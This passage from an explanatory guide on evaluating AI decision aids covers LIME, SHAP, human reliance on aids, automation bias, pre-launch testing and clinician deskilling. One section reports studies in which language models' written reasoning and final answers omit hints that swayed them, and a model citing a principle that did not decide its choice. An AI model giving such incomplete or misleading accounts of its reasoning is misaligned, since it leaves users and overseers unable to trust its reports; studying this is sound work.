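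Ribeiro and colleagues warned that an explanation can be accurate near one case and wrong elsewhere. They added that some models' outputs change so sharply, even among very similar cases, that no simple formula fits. LIME can measure how well its formula matches the opaque model on the made-up cases, so a buyer should ask to see that figure. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's sampling of these cases is also a source of uncertainty, so two runs on the same applicant may give different weights.

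LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were in the atheism group. The test set had not revealed this flaw because it came from the same collection as the training data.

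### How SHAP divides up a score

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which borrows a method from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with a shared taxi. If Alice calls the taxi, it costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob calls it, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. The method averages each person's added cost over the two orders, so Alice should pay $7.50 of the $20 fare and Bob $12.50.

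SHAP starts with the average score of all applicants, adds the facts about one applicant one at a time, and records how much each fact changes the expected score. It then averages each fact's changes over every possible order in which the facts could be added.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have low incomes and half have high debts, and the two are unrelated. The bank is considering two models, and would lend at 20 points or more:

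| Applicant has | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 | 40 |
| Low income only | 0 | 20 |
| High debts only | 0 | 20 |
| Both problems | 0 | 0 |

Both models have an average score of 20, and both give 0 to an applicant with both problems. With model A, whichever problem SHAP reveals first lowers the expected score from 20 to 0, and the second changes nothing. With model B, each problem lowers the expected score by 10. SHAP averages over the two orders, so it displays "income −10, debts −10" for both models.

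If the applicant pays off the debts, model B's score rises to 20 and the bank lends, but model A's score stays at 0. The applicant could not have known from the SHAP display which would happen.

Lundberg and Lee proved that their way of dividing a score is the only one that meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the parts add up to the score. This doesn't help the applicant, who wants to know what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at this kind of question. A user can't tell from the display when SHAP has done this badly, though the theorem doesn't mean that it always does. The paper also reports that running the model again with different inputs can work better. One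 extra run with the debts set to zero would answer the applicant's question.

Real models have more than two inputs. With 20 inputs there are over a million combinations to consider, so programs estimate the values, often by assuming that the inputs are unrelated. The estimate may then depend partly on how the model scores people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment.

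### The "fool's gold" charge and its critics

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, call such explanations "fool's gold". They imagine a law school that uses a neural network to choose students from their college grades and admission test scores. A rejected applicant with a test score of 175 asks what grades she would have needed. A simple formula that imitates the network well for average applicants gives a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. If she relied on the formula and raised her average to 3.2, her effort would be wasted because the network would still reject her.

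Babic and Cohen think it makes things worse that LIME would fit a new formula around this applicant, because if every applicant gets a different formula, none of them can be the rule the school applied. They compare the applicant to a man whose date tells him she is turning him down because he is under six feet tall. A month later he finds out that she is seeing someone who is 5′8″. They conclude that these explanations are insincere by design and cannot support blame or praise, which depend on the real reasons for a decision.

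The argument about planning is strong, and the loan examples support it. The argument about sincerity is weaker, because a model can respond differently to different people. In the LIME example, debts affect the score of an applicant who owes $10,000 but not the score of one who owes $3,000, so the two could get different explanations that are both true. Either explanation would be false if the bank presented it as the rule for everybody.

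Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that such explanations can still be useful, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. Like other defenders of opaque aids, they add that people's stated reasons are often inaccurate too. They also argue that a doctor who can predict how an output would change with different inputs understands something about the system, even without knowing how it works inside.

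This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the value of an explanation depend on whether it improves predictions or decisions, not on whether it looks convincing. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and others in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. A buyer can repeat this check by asking the seller to scramble the model's weights and run the explanation method again. If the highlighted areas on a scan hardly change, they don't depend on what the model learned.

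### Reasons that a language model writes

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. The steps can help a model solve a problem without being a full account of how it did so.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint, such as a remark that someone favours answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39% of the time.

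In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. A model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so ranking models by small differences would be a mistake. But even the best model left out the hint in about one in ten of these cases.

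Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers that users read. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though final answers are also much shorter, so ordinary summarising may explain some of the difference. In either case, a doctor who sees only the final answer may not learn of the influence.

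In the screening service, a referral letter could act as a hint. Suppose the letter says that the family doctor suspects the condition, and a language model then recommends a test "because of the shadow on the scan". The professional would treat the letter and the model as two separate opinions, when the model might only be repeating the letter. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints that appealed to somebody's opinion 53.9% of the time.

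In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people should not treat written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They collected 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on it as a true account of how a model works. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the figure was 40%. They also cite a warning that hint tests can make reasoning look less faithful than it is, since a model may, for example, leave out the hint but correctly report other steps that also mattered.

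A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also a study that found models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. So the steps of a long dose calculation are probably a better guide to how the model got its result than a paragraph about why a scan looks abnormal, because the model may have judged the scan at once.

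### Can the reasons predict what the model will do?

A different kind of test gives more encouraging results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had them explain their answers. Other AI models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the share of mistakes that the explanation removed:

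(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the mistakes in predictions. Removing a quarter of the mistakes, for example, would raise accuracy from 80% to 85%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

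Mayne and colleagues also found that between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the principle it cited, though respectable, had not decided its answer.

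In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that explanations helped both people and AI judges predict a model's answers to follow-up questions, although the size of the gain depended heavily on how they wrote those questions. For the AI judges, a justification written after the answer was about as useful as step-by-step reasoning written before it.

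These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can leave out one cause of an answer and still mention others that help with the next prediction. A professional should therefore treat an explanation as a hypothesis about the model. It is often helpful, but a misleading explanation looks the same as a helpful one. AI companies have since replaced many of the models in these experiments, so a buyer needs to run the test on the version it is considering.

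### Looking inside the network

Some researchers study a network's internal calculations directly. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jack Lindsey and others on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network combined a rough estimate, based on memorised sums of similar numbers, with a separate calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and saw that it had worked backwards from the hint.

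This is better evidence about a single answer than anything the model writes, because it comes from the calculation itself. But it takes specialists with access to the network, and these examples involve short sums, not patients with long medical histories. It can show that a stated reason is false or incomplete, but it can't yet fully explain to a nurse why the aid flagged a particular patient.

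### Experiments that add or remove the explanation

The best way to test whether an explanation helps people is to give it to only some of them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did this in 2023 with 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations, and by 4.4 with image explanations that highlighted the areas the model had relied on.

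The researchers also showed the clinicians a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was over 80. It lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations highlighted areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians about the model, but they prevented little, if any, of the loss in accuracy.

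Perhaps those explanations were too hard to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the easiest case, in which people see the model itself. Its 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of models that gave identical predictions. Some saw the full formula and others saw only the inputs and output. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting what the model would do, but no better at following it when they should. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

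This matters for interpretable models as well as for post hoc explanations. A nurse who can see how a points score adds up may still not notice that the result is wrong. It also shows that predicting a model's output and catching its errors are different skills, so a buyer has to test for both.

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. People decide whether checking the advice is worth the effort, and over-reliance changed with the difficulty of the maze and the explanation and with the money at stake. If the AI only names an exit in a large maze, people have to solve the maze to check the answer, but if it also draws the route, they can check whether the line runs through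 a wall.

The route to the exit, like a computer-checked proof, is useful because it can be checked, even if the AI found the exit in a completely different way. An aid that marks a suspicious spot on a scan can help a radiologist in the same way, because the radiologist can look at the spot and dismiss a false alarm. The aid helps less when it misses a tumour, because it leaves no mark for the radiologist to check.

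Results with medical images are mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and others in which highlighting made radiologists working with an AI system 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists became more likely to follow correct advice and to overrule wrong advice, which is what an explanation should help them do. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when it also highlighted parts of the image. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

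Some positive results are weaker evidence than they appear. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people follow advice more often will improve their accuracy, even an explanation with no content. To find out whether an explanation helps people judge advice, researchers have to include some wrong advice.

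### Two tests for a buyer

The screening service can test an explanation by checking whether it lets staff predict the aid's next output. It shows them past cases with the aid's output, and includes the explanation in half of them. It then changes one or two details in each case, asks staff whether the aid would still flag the patient, and runs the aid on the changed case to check their answers. Some changes should involve details missing from the explanation, such as the family doctor's suspicion, because only those changes will reveal a hidden influence.

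The service can also test whether the explanation helps staff catch errors they would otherwise miss. A year of silent running would provide about 50 missed patients and 950 false alarms. The service mixes some of each with cases the aid got right, and again shows explanations for half. If staff reject the aid's advice in 12 of 40 wrong cases without the explanation and in 20 of 40 with it, the explanation is helping, provided they don't also reject more of the correct advice.

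An explanation that passes only the prediction test is useful to an auditor looking for shortcuts, but that isn't enough reason to show it on the nurse's screen. One that passes only the error test, like the route through the maze, should be shown there, but staff shouldn't tell a patient that it is the reason the aid flagged them. If an explanation fails both tests, the service should switch it off, because it takes time to read and may make wrong advice more convincing.

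## Testing the person and the aid together

The opaque aid finds 90% of the people with the condition, but a professional decides whom the screening service refers and may overrule a correct flag or notice someone the aid missed. The earlier calculation, in which the service found 450 − 50k people, assumed that professionals keep their own view equally often whether that view is right or wrong. Real professionals may judge the aid's advice better or worse than this, so the service has to measure how well they do it.

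### Recording answers before and after advice

Counting how often people agree with an aid is not enough, because they may have reached the same answer by themselves. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. The most informative cases are those where the person and the aid disagree at first. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for them:

- **Right advice taken** (relative AI reliance): when the person was wrong at first and the aid was right, how often did the person switch to the aid's answer?
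- **Wrong advice refused** (relative self-reliance): when the person was right at first and the aid was wrong, how often did the person keep their answer?

Someone who always follows the aid accepts all of its advice, right or wrong. Perfectly appropriate reliance would mean accepting 100% of the right advice and rejecting 100% of the wrong advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these measures with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. The aid was a language model that looks up medical texts and cites them. The published figures imply this breakdown of the 736 answers:

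| Physician at first | Aid | Answers | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians followed correct advice 64% of the time (110 of 171) and refused wrong advice 65% of the time (31 of 48). Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the aid was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by always following it. They refused wrong advice 35% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, compared with 92% when they did not.

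Although the two rates are almost equal, the aid led physicians to correct far more answers than it led them to get wrong, because it was usually right when it disagreed with them. With a less accurate aid, the same physicians might have gained nothing. A buyer therefore needs to know both how often each kind of disagreement occurs and how people respond to it.

Asking for an answer first may also change how people behave. A radiologist who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it, while one who sees the aid's marks from the start may never form an independent view. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 used the answer-first method. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, which means much of this research provides little evidence about professionals using an aid in their ordinary work.

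### How many people the team finds

Let m be the aid's sensitivity, a the share of its correct flags that the professional acts on, and b the share of its misses that the professional finds anyway. Of the 500 people with the condition, the aid flags 500m, and the professional refers a share a of them. The aid misses the other 500(1 − m), and the professional finds a share b of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 500 gives

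team's sensitivity = m·a + (1 − m)·b

Here is what this means for two invented professionals:

| Professional | a | b | Team's sensitivity, aid at 90% | Team's sensitivity, aid at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.85 | 0.50 | 81.5% | 74.5% |
| Trusting | 0.99 | 0.10 | 90.1% | 72.3% |

The sceptical professional finds 25 of the 50 people the aid misses but sends home about 68 whom it flagged correctly, so together they find hardly more than the 80% that professionals find alone. The trusting professional finds only five of the people the aid misses but sends home fewer than five whom it flagged correctly.

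When the aid is this good, a professional has to overrule it selectively to improve on its results. For every person it misses, it flags nine correctly, so a professional who rejects just 2% of the correct flags has to find 18% of the people it missed to make up for it.

The more a professional trusts the aid, the more the team's sensitivity falls when the aid gets worse. For each point of sensitivity the aid loses, the team loses a − b points, which is 0.89 with the trusting professional and 0.35 with the sceptical one. When the aid's sensitivity is below about 74%, the team with the sceptical professional finds more people.

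This assumes that the trusting professional stays trusting. People may become more sceptical as they see mistakes, but some evidence suggests that they adjust too little. Buijsman describes a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and still agreed 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. In Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The treatment results showed that the classification was wrong, but the physicians struggled to learn this.

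The formula also leaves out false alarms, which a fair test has to count along with misses. To find the aid's misses, a professional has to refer some of the 8,600 people it cleared, nearly all of whom are healthy. Referring 5% of the healthy ones would add about 430 false alarms to the aid's 950, though the total would be lower if the professional also rejected some of those 950.

### Ignoring good advice

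Schemmer and colleagues ran the experiment in which people kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, saw advice from an AI system that was 86% accurate, and could then change their answers. They earned more for each correct answer. According to Buijsman, their accuracy was 55.5% without the aid and 53.9% with it.

Those two accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the 72%. If people had followed the aid in a random 28% of disagreements, they would have reached about 64% (0.28 × 86% + 0.72 × 55.5%). If they instead fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, and their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, they must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one at nearly every opportunity, but from a wrong answer to a right one only about one time in seven, which would be very odd. The two accuracy figures may come from groups that differed to begin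 with, so they are weak evidence that the aid did no good. The 72% is better evidence of under-reliance, because people who were right little more often than a coin toss mostly kept their own answers when they disagreed with a much more accurate aid.

### Recruiters with better and worse aids

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether a better aid can make people careless. The experiment involved 181 professional recruiters, who each decided which of 44 applicants to interview, solely on the basis of mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone, and the others had an aid whose accuracy they knew. After 12 practice applications with feedback, the remaining 32 counted:

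| Aid | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the aid | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

The evidence that recruiters did worse with the better aid is thin, although people often cite this experiment as showing it. The one-point difference in recruiters' accuracy between the 75% and 85% aids could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was larger on a score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, but even that was borderline (p ≈ 0.05). There is much clearer evidence that recruiters with the worse aid spent about 50% more time on each application. The safest conclusion is that ten extra points of accuracy in the aid produced no visible improvement in the decisions.

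Dell'Acqua explains the danger with a simple model. Suppose checking an application always reveals the right answer, but a recruiter checks only when the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If an aid has a 12% chance of being wrong, the recruiter checks and gets the answer right. If a better aid has an 8% chance of being wrong, the recruiter doesn't check and is wrong 8% of the time. So a better aid can lead to worse decisions, at least until it is nearly perfect.

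The mechanism is plausible, but the model assumes that effort always succeeds, whereas recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Carelessness also can't explain why the team did so much worse than the 85% aid, because recruiters who accepted every recommendation without thinking would have been right 85% of the time. Even recruiters with the perfect aid, who had read that it was right in more than 99% of cases, overruled it about 15% of the time.

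### What many experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual results vary.

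Much depended on which that was. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). One group of researchers happened to find both patterns using the same design for two tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
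| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI system has misidentified one, while someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, nearly all new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments did not test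 the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the data may contain errors, but it is reassuring that the pattern matches their earlier, conventional review.

The screening service makes yes-or-no decisions, and its aid is better at them than its professionals are. Adding a person has tended to lower accuracy in this situation, so the service should expect the team to find more than 400 people but fewer than 450. This is only a starting guess, because results varied enormously between experiments.

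Results were more hopeful when people could talk to the AI system. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Conversation with GPT-4o, which was right 71% of the time by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. A model that scored only 39% alone still raised it by 16 points, and people improved even on questions the AI system couldn't solve.

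Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice but could not reply. In that experiment, people with the aid did worse than people working alone on every question the AI system got wrong. The two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason the results differed. But most screening aids are like the AI system in the older experiment, because they display a flag that users cannot reply to.

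### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias, first described by researchers in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that demonstrated this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

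*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar experiment with a language model. The 2025 trial involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

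About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice was enough protection. Because every physician could consult the AI system, the trial shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided.

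The comparison with unaided work matters because doctors and AI systems often make the same mistakes independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this overlap in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the doctor saw suggestions from an AI assistant. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background, unseen by the doctor.

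When the assistant was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who had not seen it. Only the 17-point difference could reflect over-reliance on the advice, and with so few cases it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62% to 75%. The study lists the company that makes the assistant as an affiliation, so an independent repeat is desirable, but its design is better than that of many larger studies.

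Researchers planted many more errors in these experiments than a good model would make, to study how doctors respond to wrong advice. The results therefore do not show that language models make doctors worse on average. The doctors' response corresponds roughly to b in the team formula, and the harm it does in practice depends on how often the aid is wrong.

### Should the aid decide alone?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a blunt conclusion from Dell'Acqua's experiment: employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. The argument is roughly as follows:

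1. On some tasks, the aid alone makes fewer mistakes than a person using the aid.
2. The extra mistakes harm people, and employing the person costs money.
3. So the aid should decide such cases alone, unless the person contributes something that is worth the extra mistakes and the cost.

The evidence for step 1 also includes trials with doctors. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the doctors with AI were still not clearly better than AI alone.

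One objection is that these experiments give people and AI systems the same written information. In a clinic, a doctor may also notice that a patient is confused, or know that last week's blood sample went missing. A person who has information the aid lacks can add something that even a careful reading of the written case would miss. The objection is a good one where people have such information, but a radiologist who sees only the scan and the patient's age may have little to add.

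Removing the person on the basis of results from a period when the aid worked well is also risky. If the aid's sensitivity fell to 70%, the sceptical professional's team would find 74.5% of people with the condition. An aid working alone would find 70%, and nobody would be making independent judgements that might reveal the fall. But this is a reason to have people check the aid regularly on a sample of cases, which doesn't require a person to decide every case.

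The objection that accuracy is not everything is harder to answer with experiments. A patient may be entitled to a decision by someone who can give reasons and correct a mistake, and the law treats solely automated decisions differently. Step 3 allows for this, but it rules out keeping a person in the process merely because human involvement sounds safe. A sceptical professional using the 90% aid misses about 42 more diagnoses a year than the aid would alone, and a manager who wants that arrangement should be able to say what benefit justifies them.

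The argument is strongest for narrow, repetitive decisions where the person has no information that the aid lacks and the results eventually become known. Few of the published experiments tested the obvious compromise, in which people handle only the cases or parts of a task that they do better than the aid.

### A test before launch

The screening service can run its own experiment on past patients whose condition is now known. It needs to compare:

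- professionals without the aid, while the aid processes the same cases unseen;
- professionals with the aid, on the screen they would use every day;
- the aid alone, which takes no extra work because its outputs are already on file.

If the transparent score is a serious alternative, the test should also include professionals working with that score. Each professional should work both with and without the aid, on different cases assigned at random, so that a few unusually good people don't distort the comparison. In a separate session, the service can ask professionals for their answers before and after they see the advice, to find out why they do well or badly with the aid.

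As in the test of explanations, the wrong advice should come from mistakes the aid made during silent running, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. If there are too few real mistakes, the service can alter some outputs. *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registered trial plan, has sensible rules for such changes: the errors should be subtle and clinically significant, trained doctors should be able to identify them, and the cases should come in random order.

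Nobody should plant errors in the advice on a current patient. If the service mixes test cases into the ordinary queue, it must make sure that a decision on one cannot trigger a letter or an appointment. Staff should know beforehand that some advice will be wrong, and be told afterwards which advice it was. The warning and the unusually high number of errors will probably make them more alert than they are in routine work, so the test is likely to overestimate b.

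Suppose the service tests 100 people whom the aid flagged correctly and 50 whom it missed, with these results:

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, of the 100 the aid flagged | 84 | 96 |
| Referred, of the 50 the aid missed | 22 | 15 |
| Sensitivity, by the team formula | 80.0% | 89.4% |

The formula corrects for the share of misses, which is a third in these cases and a tenth in normal use. Over a year, the aid would lead professionals to find 54 people they would otherwise have missed, and to miss seven they would otherwise have found. If each result comes from a different case, the 95% interval for the net gain of 9.4 points runs from about 2 to 17 points. Having several professionals judge the same 150 cases would narrow the interval, but by less than the same number of judgements on new cases would.

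The service should write down which results would stop the launch before it sees any. One is an interval for the net gain, at an equal false-alarm rate, that includes zero. Another is a loss concentrated among the people it would harm most. If the seven extra misses were all advanced cancers and the 54 extra finds were mostly harmless ones, the aid would do harm despite finding more cancers overall. The service should also look separately at complicated cases, since Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that conventional aids may help least with the decisions on which experts most want support.

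If professionals using the aid do better than professionals alone but worse than the aid alone, the service can still launch, but it should reconsider what it asks the professionals to do.

Finally, the test shows how far the aid can decline before it becomes a liability. The team falls to the professionals' own 80% when the aid's sensitivity is

(0.80 − b) / (a − b)

With a = 0.96 and b = 0.30, that happens at about 76%, and a fall that far would very probably trigger the stopping threshold of 20 misses per quarter within one quarter. With the sceptical professional's a = 0.85 and b = 0.50, it happens at 86%. A fall to 85% has only about a 40% chance of triggering the threshold in any quarter. The service should not launch on those terms, because it could be worse off with the aid for months before anyone noticed.

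## Measuring whether experienced people lose skill

In the test before launch, the screening service's professionals find 80% of the people with the condition without the aid. If their unaided rate falls once they use the aid every day, the service will miss more people with the condition whenever the aid is unavailable, and the professionals may notice fewer of the aid's mistakes.

### How an aid can weaken a skill

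The most obvious cause is lack of practice. A radiologist who used to search every scan for signs of disease, but now mostly confirms or dismisses the aid's marks, may slowly get worse at searching.

Attention can fall much faster than skill. Someone who expects a program to catch what they miss may look less carefully, and may keep doing so on days when the program is off.

Professionals can also lose feedback on their own judgement, so they can get worse at a task without noticing. If the aid marks a tumour before the doctor has looked, the doctor never finds out whether they would have spotted it.

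The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described why skill loss matters most when an automatic system fails. The operator of an industrial plant must then take over, using cognitive skill to diagnose the fault and manual skill to bring the plant under control. An experienced operator moves the plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only watched the controls for years may perform more like the beginner. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that people also need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

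Bainbridge also observed that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If the screening service lets its aid handle the clear cases and sends professionals only the uncertain ones, they will no longer see the easy cases that used to remind them what a typical case looks like.

### Lost skill or less effort?

A person has lost a skill if they can no longer do the task as well even when they try. If they still can but don't, their effort has fallen. Either can lead them to miss a patient's disease, but the difference matters to a manager because a reminder or a slower schedule may restore effort, while only practice restores a skill.

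Suppose the professionals' unaided sensitivity in routine work falls from 80% to 72%. The service could ask the same people to judge a set of past cases, and tell them that there is no aid and that their results will count. If they find 80% of the positive cases again, they still have the skill. If they find only 72% while trying hard, they have probably lost some of it.

Recovery speed and time spent on each case can also help distinguish carelessness from lost skill. Careless habits can disappear within days of the aid's removal, whereas a lost skill should return gradually with practice. People who look at each case for half as long as they used to may be hurrying, but people who look just as long and still miss more have probably lost skill.

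A formal test is not enough by itself, because people try harder when they know someone is testing them. They could pass it comfortably and still miss more cases in ordinary work.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling from medical AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

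At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

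| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the aid arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, aid off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, aid on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

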